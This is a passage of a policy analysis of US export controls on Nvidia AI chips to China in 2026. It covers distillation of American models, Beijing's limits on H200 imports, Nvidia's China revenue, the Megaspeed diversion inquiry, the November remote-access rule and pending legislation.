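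The same report quotes an industry expert's estimate that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would invest about 450 billion yuan (more than $60 billion) in 2026. Brookings had blamed Chinese developers' shortage of computing power partly on a lack of capital. That may still be true of smaller companies, but ByteDance could afford many H200s.

### How distillation narrows the gap

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer has to pay for the questions and a much cheaper round of training, but not for the experiments, including the failed ones, that the stronger model's maker ran to get good answers.

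On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials defended it as standard practice, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

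The officials have a point, because developers everywhere use distillation, often to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The American complaint is about copying a competitor's model against its terms of use.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the other evidence better, since DeepSeek and others have also improved efficiency and trained on large numbers of Nvidia's chips. But the effects are hard for outsiders to separate, and both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. American officials would rather blame copying than their own failed controls, while Chinese developers want credit for their models.

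If the official is right, refusing to sell H200s will do less to keep Chinese models behind than Amodei originally implied. A Chinese company doesn't need a hundred thousand H200s to collect answers from Claude, because Claude runs on chips from Anthropic's suppliers.

Distillation doesn't remove the need for chips, however. A company that has distilled a model still has to run it, and running a million copies takes the same computing power whether the company invented the model or imitated it. The cyberattacks that Patel described and the automated research that Amodei expects to speed up progress both depend on running many copies at once.

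Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query, so DeepSeek can't distill a model that Anthropic uses only internally. If American developers keep more of their best models to themselves while using them to build the next ones, Chinese companies will have less to copy and will need more computing power of their own to keep up.

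## Whether sales keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia

Any estimate of how much compute the H200 would add to China assumes that Chinese companies receive the chips. For most of 2026 they received hardly any, mainly because their own government stood in the way.

Neither side had planned for that. Both sides' predictions depended on Chinese companies buying a lot of H200s. Trump's officials and Jensen Huang expected Chinese developers who could buy Nvidia's chips to keep writing for CUDA, which would leave Huawei with fewer customers. Opponents expected large numbers of chips to arrive and do harm. Moolenaar (2025) warned Lutnick that China could get "potentially millions of chips" far better than its own. Matt Pottinger told a House hearing in January that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over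 Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Amodei didn't forecast a number, but he too worried about what China would do with the chips.

### From January to December 2026

David Sacks said on 12 December 2025 that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted independence in semiconductors, Particle News reports. Beijing had not publicly approved any H200 imports at that point. BIS eased its rule on 13 January, a month after Sacks, the administration's own AI adviser, had said that the strategy was failing. His remark was still circulating that day, and Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, mentioned it directly below the news of the change.

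Some of the delay that winter came from the American side. In February Nvidia had reportedly not yet accepted all the licence conditions, and the company later complained that review and licensing had taken "more than half a year", according to ABC News. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. In April Lutnick explained to senators why Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China.

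By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips, and its records for that date list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". A shortage of American licences can't explain the low sales after that. In its filing for the quarter that ended on 26 July, Nvidia (2026) said it couldn't sell all the chips it had licences for because the Chinese government had restricted the sales.

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more Chinese companies were getting American licences for Nvidia's H200 chips by mid-July. But deliveries to mainland China and Hong Kong were still tiny, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

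Beijing relented slightly in August and cleared the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

That condition is puzzling, because the January rule offers case-by-case review only for chips going to China or Macau. The chips may have been meant for Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China but Beijing runs as a separate customs territory. A data centre there could therefore satisfy both governments. If this was the plan, ByteDance and Tencent would get some of the compute they wanted, while mainland data centres would remain a market for Chinese chips.

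Nvidia's H200 sales to China didn't last long. In the week of 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping the chips there, and a spokesperson confirmed three days later that shipments had stopped despite the approvals. Huang still defended the sales to two House committees on 1 December. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter that includes December assumes no revenue from data centre chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

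### What Washington had licensed

Outsiders argued about the policy for most of the year without knowing how many chips BIS had approved. Shepardson and Freifeld reported in July that Kessler had given Congress a confidential list of applications but wouldn't elaborate in public. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November cover approvals across 21 applications from December 2025 through May 2026.

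EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) names seven of the buyers, listed here with subsidiaries counted under their parents:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
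| Total | 272,000 | 300,000 |

These buyers account for 572,000 of the approved chips. The 75,000 Nvidia chips for ByteDance and for Tencent are fewer than the 100,000 that James reported in August. BIS may have approved more after May, or the August figure may be rough.

More than half of the chips in the table are AMD's, which use AMD's own software, ROCm, instead of CUDA. A Chinese company that bought them would be moving some of its work off Nvidia's system. The sales might still keep the company on American hardware, but they would do little to maintain the hold on developers that Huang and the White House described.

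In its filing, Nvidia describes the licences as covering "small amounts" of H200s, which is fair by Nvidia's standards. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the 272,000 Nvidia chips in the table would bring in $6.8 billion, or about 8 percent of what its data centre business earned in a single quarter. The amount is much larger by Chinese standards, since Huawei's whole output for 2026 has the processing power of about 880,000 H200s.

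### What Nvidia earned in China

Nvidia sold $89 billion of data centre products in the quarter to 26 July. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that H200s for customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of that, or under $890 million. At $25,000 a chip, that is fewer than 36,000 H200s. A lower price would mean more chips, but the total would still be a small part of what BIS had approved.

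The company also took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year for H200 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use. The charge was small, at about 0.2 percent of revenue for the half-year.

Nvidia had already had similar trouble with a weaker chip, the H20. It took a $4.5 billion charge when the US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025. By late October it had made only about $50 million from H20s under the licences that followed, according to Game Industry Library (2025). Although American restrictions led to the H20 charge and Chinese restrictions led to the H200 charge, US licences did not bring the customers back in either case.

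The H200s that Nvidia did sell were less profitable than its other products because Nvidia paid the 25 percent import tariff and was "unable to pass along any of the tariff" to Chinese buyers. If a chip sold for $100 and cost $25 to make, matching Nvidia's overall gross margin of 75 percent, a tariff on the full price would take another $25 and cut the margin to 50 percent. The real figures for the H200 will differ, but Kress confirmed that these sales lowered the company's margins.

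The buyers' refusal to pay more is a small piece of evidence that they didn't depend on Nvidia, since a company that can't do without a product usually accepts a higher price for it. It doesn't prove that they had good alternatives. They may have been in a strong position only because Nvidia had old stock to clear and Beijing was limiting purchases.

A different figure in the filing can give the impression that business in China was booming. Nvidia reports revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters. The totals for customers from China and Hong Kong, with earlier quarters worked out from the half-year figures, are:

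| Quarter ending in | Revenue ($ billions) | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 9.7 | 22% |
| July 2025 | 4.0 | 9% |
| April 2026 | 4.6 | 6% |
| July 2026 | 7.9 | 8% |

At least $7 billion of the July 2026 figure did not come from H200s shipped under the new licences. Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and companies that assemble graphics cards and servers, and it warns that the final customer and the shipping address may be in a different country. The money could therefore have come from gaming cards sold in China, servers that a Chinese manufacturer built for someone else, or equipment for data centres abroad, so it isn't a measure of how many AI chips entered China.

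The autumn quarter confirmed that Nvidia could do without the H200 sales. In August Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the three months to 25 October, assuming none from data centre chips in China. It reported $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres, though its headline results don't give a separate figure for the H200. Kress, by then also interim chief executive, forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, again excluding China, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*.

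### How much of the market Chinese makers have taken

Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to zero by October 2025. He has an interest in making the loss sound large, but licensed H20 sales of only $50 million support the zero figure, at least for AI chips that Nvidia could legally ship to China.

Chinese makers have clearly replaced Nvidia as the main suppliers of AI chips in China. Epoch AI's figures imply that they will make the equivalent of about 1.1 million H200s in 2026. If H200s reached the 1 percent ceiling in both the July and October quarters, Nvidia would have shipped about 79,000 of them, and Chinese makers would have supplied about 93 percent of the processing power that they and Nvidia added in China that year. The estimate leaves out AMD's deliveries and any chips that entered without a licence. It also measures processing power, whereas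 Huang was probably talking about sales.

Huawei has gained most in volume and will make nearly twice as many AI chips in 2026 as in 2025. Smaller makers were doing well before Trump approved the H200. On one day in August 2025, shares in the AI chipmaker Cambricon rose 15.7 percent and overtook shares in the liquor company Kweichow Moutai as the most expensive in China, according to Fortune (2025). SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, rose 10.4 percent. Share prices only reflect what investors expect, but these investors were betting on Chinese chips while Nvidia was allowed to sell the H20.

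### Did the controls cause the change?

Huang told investors in May 2025 that American restrictions had strengthened Nvidia's Chinese competitors, according to EconoTimes. The revenue table gives some support to his claim. Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers fell by nearly 60 percent between the April and July quarters of 2025, right after Washington imposed the H20 licence requirement. Some buyers may have stockpiled earlier because they expected new restrictions, which would exaggerate the fall. Even so, China's government had let its companies buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia products every quarter, and the American government was the first to interrupt the H20 trade.

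But Beijing wanted Chinese chips long before the first broad American controls on AI chips in 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the semiconductor industry in 2014, and a year later its industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, called for the country to make most of its own chips. Given those aims, Beijing might have closed the market to Nvidia as soon as Huawei had an adequate product, whatever Washington did.

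The events of 2026 fit both explanations, so they can't settle which is right. If the controls had driven China away, Chinese officials might well refuse the H200 when it became available, because they had learned that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. They might equally refuse it if they had always meant to replace Nvidia and now felt able to. Deciding between the explanations would require knowing what Beijing would have done if Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips all along.

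Beijing tolerated large purchases for about a decade after it adopted its plan for self-sufficiency, then began discouraging them in the summer of 2025. By then Washington had cut off sales of the H20 and restored them within three months, which favours Huang's explanation. Huawei had also begun selling the CloudMatrix 384, which favours his critics' explanation. The two changes probably worked together, since an unreliable foreign supplier makes a mediocre domestic one more attractive.

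Huawei also could not have filled all the orders that Nvidia lost, because factory yields and a shortage of memory limit how many chips it can make. A protected market does give Huawei revenue and customers who help it improve its software. Those benefits take years to appear in production figures, so it is too early to judge how much the controls have helped the company.

### What the low sales do to each case

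The administration's case has weakened the most, because its plan to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia needed Beijing's consent, and Beijing mostly withheld it. Pottinger's other prediction, that sales would not discourage China from building its own chips, has held up well so far.

Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell them more than 3.4 million, and the leading Chinese laboratories do most of their training on Nvidia hardware. Programmers may therefore depend on CUDA as much as Huang says. But Huang overlooks that the Chinese government, not the programmers, makes the final decision. Their dependence on Nvidia gives the government a reason to limit purchases, so the more they depend on CUDA, the less likely it is to allow unlimited sales.

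Huang can answer that 2026 was a poor test, because Nvidia was offering an old chip, with a tariff and intrusive conditions, after Washington had repeatedly changed the rules for three years. Sales that began earlier and on better terms might have gone differently. This argument is reasonable, but it is about a policy the US can no longer adopt, and it gives little support to the sales Trump approved.

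Events outside China also weaken Huang's warning that Chinese open models designed for Huawei's chips would win Huawei customers in other countries. Nvidia told investors about a similar risk in its filing, that open models might run mainly on competitors' hardware. Yet on the August earnings call, after a year of very low sales to China, Huang said "nearly all open models run on NVIDIA", and Kress named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and other Chinese models among them. Both were trying to reassure shareholders, and a year may be too short for the effect to appear. But by then, losing China had not hurt Nvidia's business elsewhere in the way Huang had expected.

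China has so far gained little of the compute that Amodei wanted to deny it, at least through licensed sales. If Nvidia shipped 79,000 H200s, they added about 7 percent to the processing power that China produced for itself in 2026. If training costs fall as fast as Amodei guesses, those chips would save Chinese developers less than three weeks, compared with about five months for all the approved chips. Pottinger's military fears have not really been tested either, because so few chips arrived.

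This doesn't vindicate the decision to allow the sales. Washington had approved nearly 880,000 chips, and Beijing kept most of them out. American security benefited from a choice that Chinese officials made for their own reasons and could reverse. They may be more tempted to reverse it if the shortage that Tencent and Alibaba complained about in November gets worse. Nvidia has stopped shipping for now, but the January rule remains in effect.

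Beijing may also have found a use for the H200 that neither side predicted. FDD (2026) argued in July that limited purchases ease the strain on Chinese companies and buy time for a fuller move to domestic chips. On this view, China can admit enough H200s to keep its best developers working and refuse the rest so that Huawei keeps its customers. The August approvals fit this view, since they went to two of the largest buyers, case by case, and kept most of the chips off the mainland. If that was the strategy, Beijing used it sparingly. Even 79,000 chips would have eased the shortage only a little, and shipments stopped within three months of the first approvals.

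## Smuggling, rented computing power and the tighter rules of late 2026

Nvidia shipped few H200s to China in 2026, but Chinese companies were using other American chips that the US government had never approved for sale to them. Middlemen could send chips to China without a licence, which officials call diversion, or Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries and use them remotely. Both routes could provide access to Blackwell chips as well as older ones.

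### Diversion and renting

Diverting the chips to China is illegal. In the usual account, a company outside China buys them, misstates who will use them or where, and passes them on through other firms. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that the Trump administration has charged 17 people in six investigations over billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nobody knows how many chips have reached China this way, but in 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

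Renting was mostly legal until November 2026. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not import. Distance matters little for training, because most of the data moves between chips inside the data centre. The developer sends its data and programs and gets back a finished model.

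Nvidia has long argued that data centres built with smuggled chips are a dead end, because it provides service and support only for authorised products. That is a fair point about smuggling, but it doesn't apply to renting, because the owner of a rented data centre can be an ordinary Nvidia customer with full support.

### Megaspeed's purchases

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. American investigators suspect it of diverting chips, and Chinese companies' use of rented chips has also come up.

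In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they bought their chips. Three weeks later, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, transferred Megaspeed to a newly created Singaporean company. Drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*, McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days after the transfer. At the time Megaspeed had no customers and had never run a data centre. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

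Alibaba then signed up as its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars, which it spent on AI chips. Sellers didn't need a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. The timing of the transfer looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that Megaspeed was a front. BIS's rule depended on where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, and a Chinese citizen can own a business that is actually run from Singapore.

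Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records, which cover 110 contracts from 2024 and 2025 worth $13.3 billion, according to The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026). Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid or owed some of the largest sums, including a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for an order of 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

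Both sums come to about $3.45 million a system, so the "deposit" seems to have covered the full price. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs roughly that much. If the systems were such racks, and the two contracts were for different machines, Apex was paying for about 76,000 Blackwell chips. Those would have as much processing power as 190,000 H200s, more than twice the most that Nvidia could have shipped to China under licence by late October 2026.

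However, the orders don't prove that the hardware was delivered, and the records don't make clear whether any of it entered mainland China. The $13.3 billion may also count some machines twice, once when Megaspeed bought them and again when it supplied them to a customer. Megaspeed and Alibaba both deny breaking American rules.

In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. This stopped Nvidia's own sales, but Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from some of the many server makers that Nvidia supplies. McGuire suggests that one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The US restricts exports to Inspur but not sales to Chinese companies inside the United States, so Aivres can buy AI chips there without a licence.

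### The investigations

The two departments' joint statement of 16 November 2026 gives the official chronology. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department afterwards took the lead in a criminal investigation. No charges had been made public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

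How the case changed hands is in dispute. *The New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the newspaper's claim that the inquiry then stopped. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". The joint statement confirms that Justice took over and promises to correct inaccurate reporting, but it doesn't mention the lawyer. The lawyer's contact is therefore still an allegation, and nobody has shown publicly that it led to the transfer.

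Singapore has also investigated Alice Huang, whom its government described as a former chief executive, chairwoman and key controller of Megaspeed. Police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026). But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and the government barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. The company says Huang left in August 2025, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026).

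On 23 November the US put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Officials will review licence applications for them under a presumption of denial. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't say any diversion took place. An Entity List decision needs much less evidence than a conviction.

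Six months earlier, the same bureau's records showed approval for Alibaba to buy 75,000 Nvidia chips. By then, Commerce had been looking into Megaspeed for more than a year.

Megaspeed has stood by a December 2025 statement that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia inspected it repeatedly and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia has also said that the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). An inspector can confirm that chips are in their racks on the day of a visit, but not who has been using them. Megaspeed could therefore be telling the truth about smuggling and still have let Alibaba use Blackwell chips, which would probably have been lawful. Nvidia's word "debunked" is also too strong, because the Justice Department was still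 investigating the matter.

### Huang's resignation and testimony

The Megaspeed investigation came to involve Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, through Alice Huang, who is not related to him. On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing, and that surveillance of her for the smuggling inquiry had revealed her close relationship with him. Nvidia opened its own investigation. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and the company reinstated him less than two weeks later.

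The relationship matters for export controls only if it affected how Nvidia treated Megaspeed, and no public evidence shows that it did. Reuters could not verify the spying claim, and two of its sources said the agencies were still trying to establish her connection with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing rejects the allegation, and Nvidia says it has no reason to believe that national security or its own secrets were compromised.

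Huang appeared before House committees from 1 December and before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. McGuire calls the Senate hearing Huang's first public testimony since the scandal began, so the House sessions were evidently closed. Lawmakers said testimony from Nvidia's general counsel had differed from Huang's, according to ABC News. Without a public record of the House sessions, it is hard to judge how much the difference matters.

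Huang told the senators he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China through smugglers. In May 2025 he had said publicly that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, and an Nvidia spokesperson had mocked Anthropic's smuggling claims as "tall tales". Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records the same month. If the request came after both remarks, they could have been sincere, but they were still far too confident.

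Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he didn't give a number. He testified that he hadn't known of any diversion by Megaspeed at the time, and that he couldn't answer for the companies his customers sold to. The second point has some merit, since a manufacturer can't follow every chip through several resellers. But Nvidia itself certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider when Megaspeed had almost no money and had changed hands four days earlier.

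McGuire, who favours strict controls, thinks the hearings revealed at least "a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia". He sometimes writes as if the diversion were proven, which it isn't. His main request is that investigators work out with Nvidia and its customers how many chips went to which data centres, which is reasonable whoever is right. The hearings didn't establish that number, and estimates of China's computing power depend on it.

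### The rule of 16 November

BIS announced its new rule on the same day as the joint statement. The Federal Register published it on 19 November as document 2026-23529, and it took effect at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring the limits on remote use into line with those on physical shipments.

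The rule requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. It also restores licence requirements for dozens of other countries. Companies with American headquarters can still equip data centres in the five named countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment. A new Singaporean company, like Megaspeed in 2023, would now need a licence for its first chip.

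The rule also covers renting. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies "significant" computing power, which Morrison Foerster says means a combined TPP above 12 million. Dividing by each chip's TPP gives about 760 H200s, or 333 Blackwell B200s, which would fill fewer than five racks. The two Apex contracts, by comparison, were for more than a thousand systems.

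Data centres that share work over a network count as one for this limit. Otherwise, a Chinese company could stay under the limit at each of many connected sites and still train a large model across them. The rule also applies to data centre owners who start renting to Chinese customers years after buying the chips. Existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence for their current Chinese customers.

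The weak point is the word "knowledge". In export law it includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself simply by not asking, but the government still has to show what the seller knew. A buyer that hides its real customers might deceive an honest exporter. Morrison Foerster also says that some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies are contestable. Prosecutors may need those assertions if they can't prove that Megaspeed's chips went to China.

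The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. TSMC and Samsung must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless BIS trusts the designer or they can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways they can do so, depending on where the designer and its parent company are. McGuire says this restores Biden-era limits on Chinese shell companies that officials had not been fully enforcing. He has suggested that TSMC made many of the processors in Huawei's older chips, so the gap in enforcement may have mattered a great deal.

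Unusually, the announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, though it is formally a Commerce rule. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, links this to reports of a long disagreement inside the administration, in which Commerce supposedly wanted a more lenient approach. He also warns that China might retaliate by restricting rare earths. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four days later that sales of older chips needed no further limits. That is consistent with the rule if the aim is to let China buy older chips under licence but keep it from using the newest ones anywhere.

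John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had been exploiting "for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Washington could have acted sooner, since the House had passed a bill on remote access by a large majority ten months earlier, as Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*.

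### The bills in Congress

A future administration could reverse the November rule as easily as this one issued it. Two bills would put parts of the policy into law.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025 after Trump approved the H200. As first written, it would have given his committee and the Senate Banking Committee 30 days to review and potentially block licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, much as Congress can review arms sales. David Sacks opposed the bill, and in January he publicly agreed with a social media post that blamed it on "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff, and singled out Amodei. Mast's committee approved the bill on 21 January, the day after Amodei's appearances at Davos, with only two members voting against it.

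In July the Senate added the AI OVERWATCH Act to its annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so the act has a much better chance of becoming law than it would alone. According to McGuire, the act would now keep Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months. In *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, Mills (2026) adds that it would give Congress more oversight of the Commerce Department's licensing. As they describe it, the act wouldn't itself ban the H200, the chip whose sale Amodei had called crazy.

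The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. These machines print circuits by shining deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water, and they are the most advanced chipmaking tools China can still get. The bill is relevant to Huang's argument that China can make its own AI chips. Machines already in Chinese factories would keep working, so the effect would build slowly as they wore out or SMIC tried to expand.

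Nvidia and AMD lobbied against parts of this programme. According to Mills, Politico reported on 29 September that both companies had stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials, hoping to get the chip provisions removed from the defence bill or softened. Their targets included the AI OVERWATCH Act and proposed changes to the Chip Security Act, a separate bill. They largely used the same arguments Huang makes in public.

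Huang's principle that Americans should come first would still let China buy Blackwell chips later. The act would fix the delay by law.

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to Nvidia's influence. In a letter on 22 September, before Xi's state visit, she asked Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations, and her office complained that Huang had refused to testify publicly under oath. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the state dinner for Xi that week. Huang testified publicly ten weeks later, after the scandal had made it much harder to refuse.

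Neither bill had become law by 5 December. McGuire expected Congress to pass both by the end of the year, along with a third measure to strengthen export controls.

### Nvidia's compliance programme

On 30 November, the day before Huang's first appearance in the House, Nvidia said it was expanding its export compliance. It is creating posts for a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice-president for global intelligence and national security, all reporting to the chief executive (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*).

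Nvidia will also ask "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use a system called Fleet Intelligence. Anadolu Ajansı's *Nvidia, ulusal güvenlik ve ihracat kontrollerine uyum programlarını genişletiyor* reports that customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS checks on them. AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans on-site checks after shipment and says the system already runs on more than 100,000 data centre chips. Nvidia makes millions of AI chips a year, so the system covers a very small share of those in use.

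If enough customers adopt it, Fleet Intelligence could make smuggling harder, because a chip smuggled out of Malaysia would stop reporting from there. It would do little about renting, because a chip training a model for Alibaba in Malaysia is still where its owner said it would be.

Congress is asking what Huang knew about a customer, yet the people in the new posts, who are responsible for preventing a repeat, will report to him. A separate line to Nvidia's board would give them more independence. Still, the programme is a significant concession by Nvidia, which eighteen months earlier had ridiculed the idea that anyone was smuggling its servers and now wants to track them.

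### Do leaks favour Amodei or Huang?

Amodei's side can argue that leaks call for stricter controls, and Huang's side that they show controls don't work. But if every leak justifies another rule, no evidence could count against the controls, and no policy could succeed if a single leak proves failure. A better test is whether Chinese companies ended up with as much computing power as they would have bought in an open market.

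The export controls have kept many chips out of China, even though they have leaked heavily. Buyers requested far more chips through the licensing system than smugglers bring in by any estimate, and Alibaba and Tencent were still short of chips in November 2026. Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed count against Huang's claim that China has all the chips it needs, because a company with enough chips would hardly commit billions of dollars to getting more through a subsidiary in Singapore.

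The affair is a bigger problem for Amodei's account of how controls work. He had thought $10 billion of trade would be hard to hide, and Megaspeed's contracts came to more than that. He was right that the government would notice, since Commerce began investigating in 2024. But Megaspeed was still signing contracts in 2025, and BIS waited until November 2026, three years after the ownership change in Singapore, to require licences for companies like it. If the next few years are as important as Amodei believes, a control that takes three years to fix may fail during the period when it is most needed.

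Much of the leakage was legal, however, because the rules allowed renting, as well as sales to a Singaporean company or to a Chinese company's American affiliate. Washington has now begun to close such gaps by changing the rules. Smuggling is harder to stop because enforcement requires inspectors, informants and help from other governments. The charges against 17 people suggest real effort, but they don't show what share of the smuggling investigators have found.

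There is little sign that H200 licences replaced the hidden chip trade in 2026. Blackwell was the more attractive chip, and Beijing was restricting H200 imports to protect Huawei. Alibaba got better hardware by renting chips in Malaysia, which left space in mainland data centres that Huawei might fill. This weakens an argument for sales that is otherwise better than simply saying that controls fail: a licensed sale lets Washington know who has the chips, while a ban may push the same buyers towards middlemen whom nobody is watching.

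Washington also keeps some control over chips that are rented rather than sold. BIS can tell the owner of a Malaysian data centre to stop serving Alibaba, and from February 2027 a provider that continues without a licence risks losing access to new American chips. If it were cut off, Alibaba would keep any model it had already trained but would need other chips to train the next one. BIS has no comparable control over an H200 in Shenzhen. For a government worried about the next few years, a rented Blackwell may therefore be less dangerous than several H200s sold to China.

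The January rule relies largely on what exporters and their Chinese buyers report, and the Megaspeed case has cast doubt on such assurances. Megaspeed had an Nvidia certificate and a Singaporean parent, and said it had passed a series of inspections, but BIS still judged it a significant risk. Amodei's case for refusing the sales gets stronger the more the licensing system depends on these assurances.
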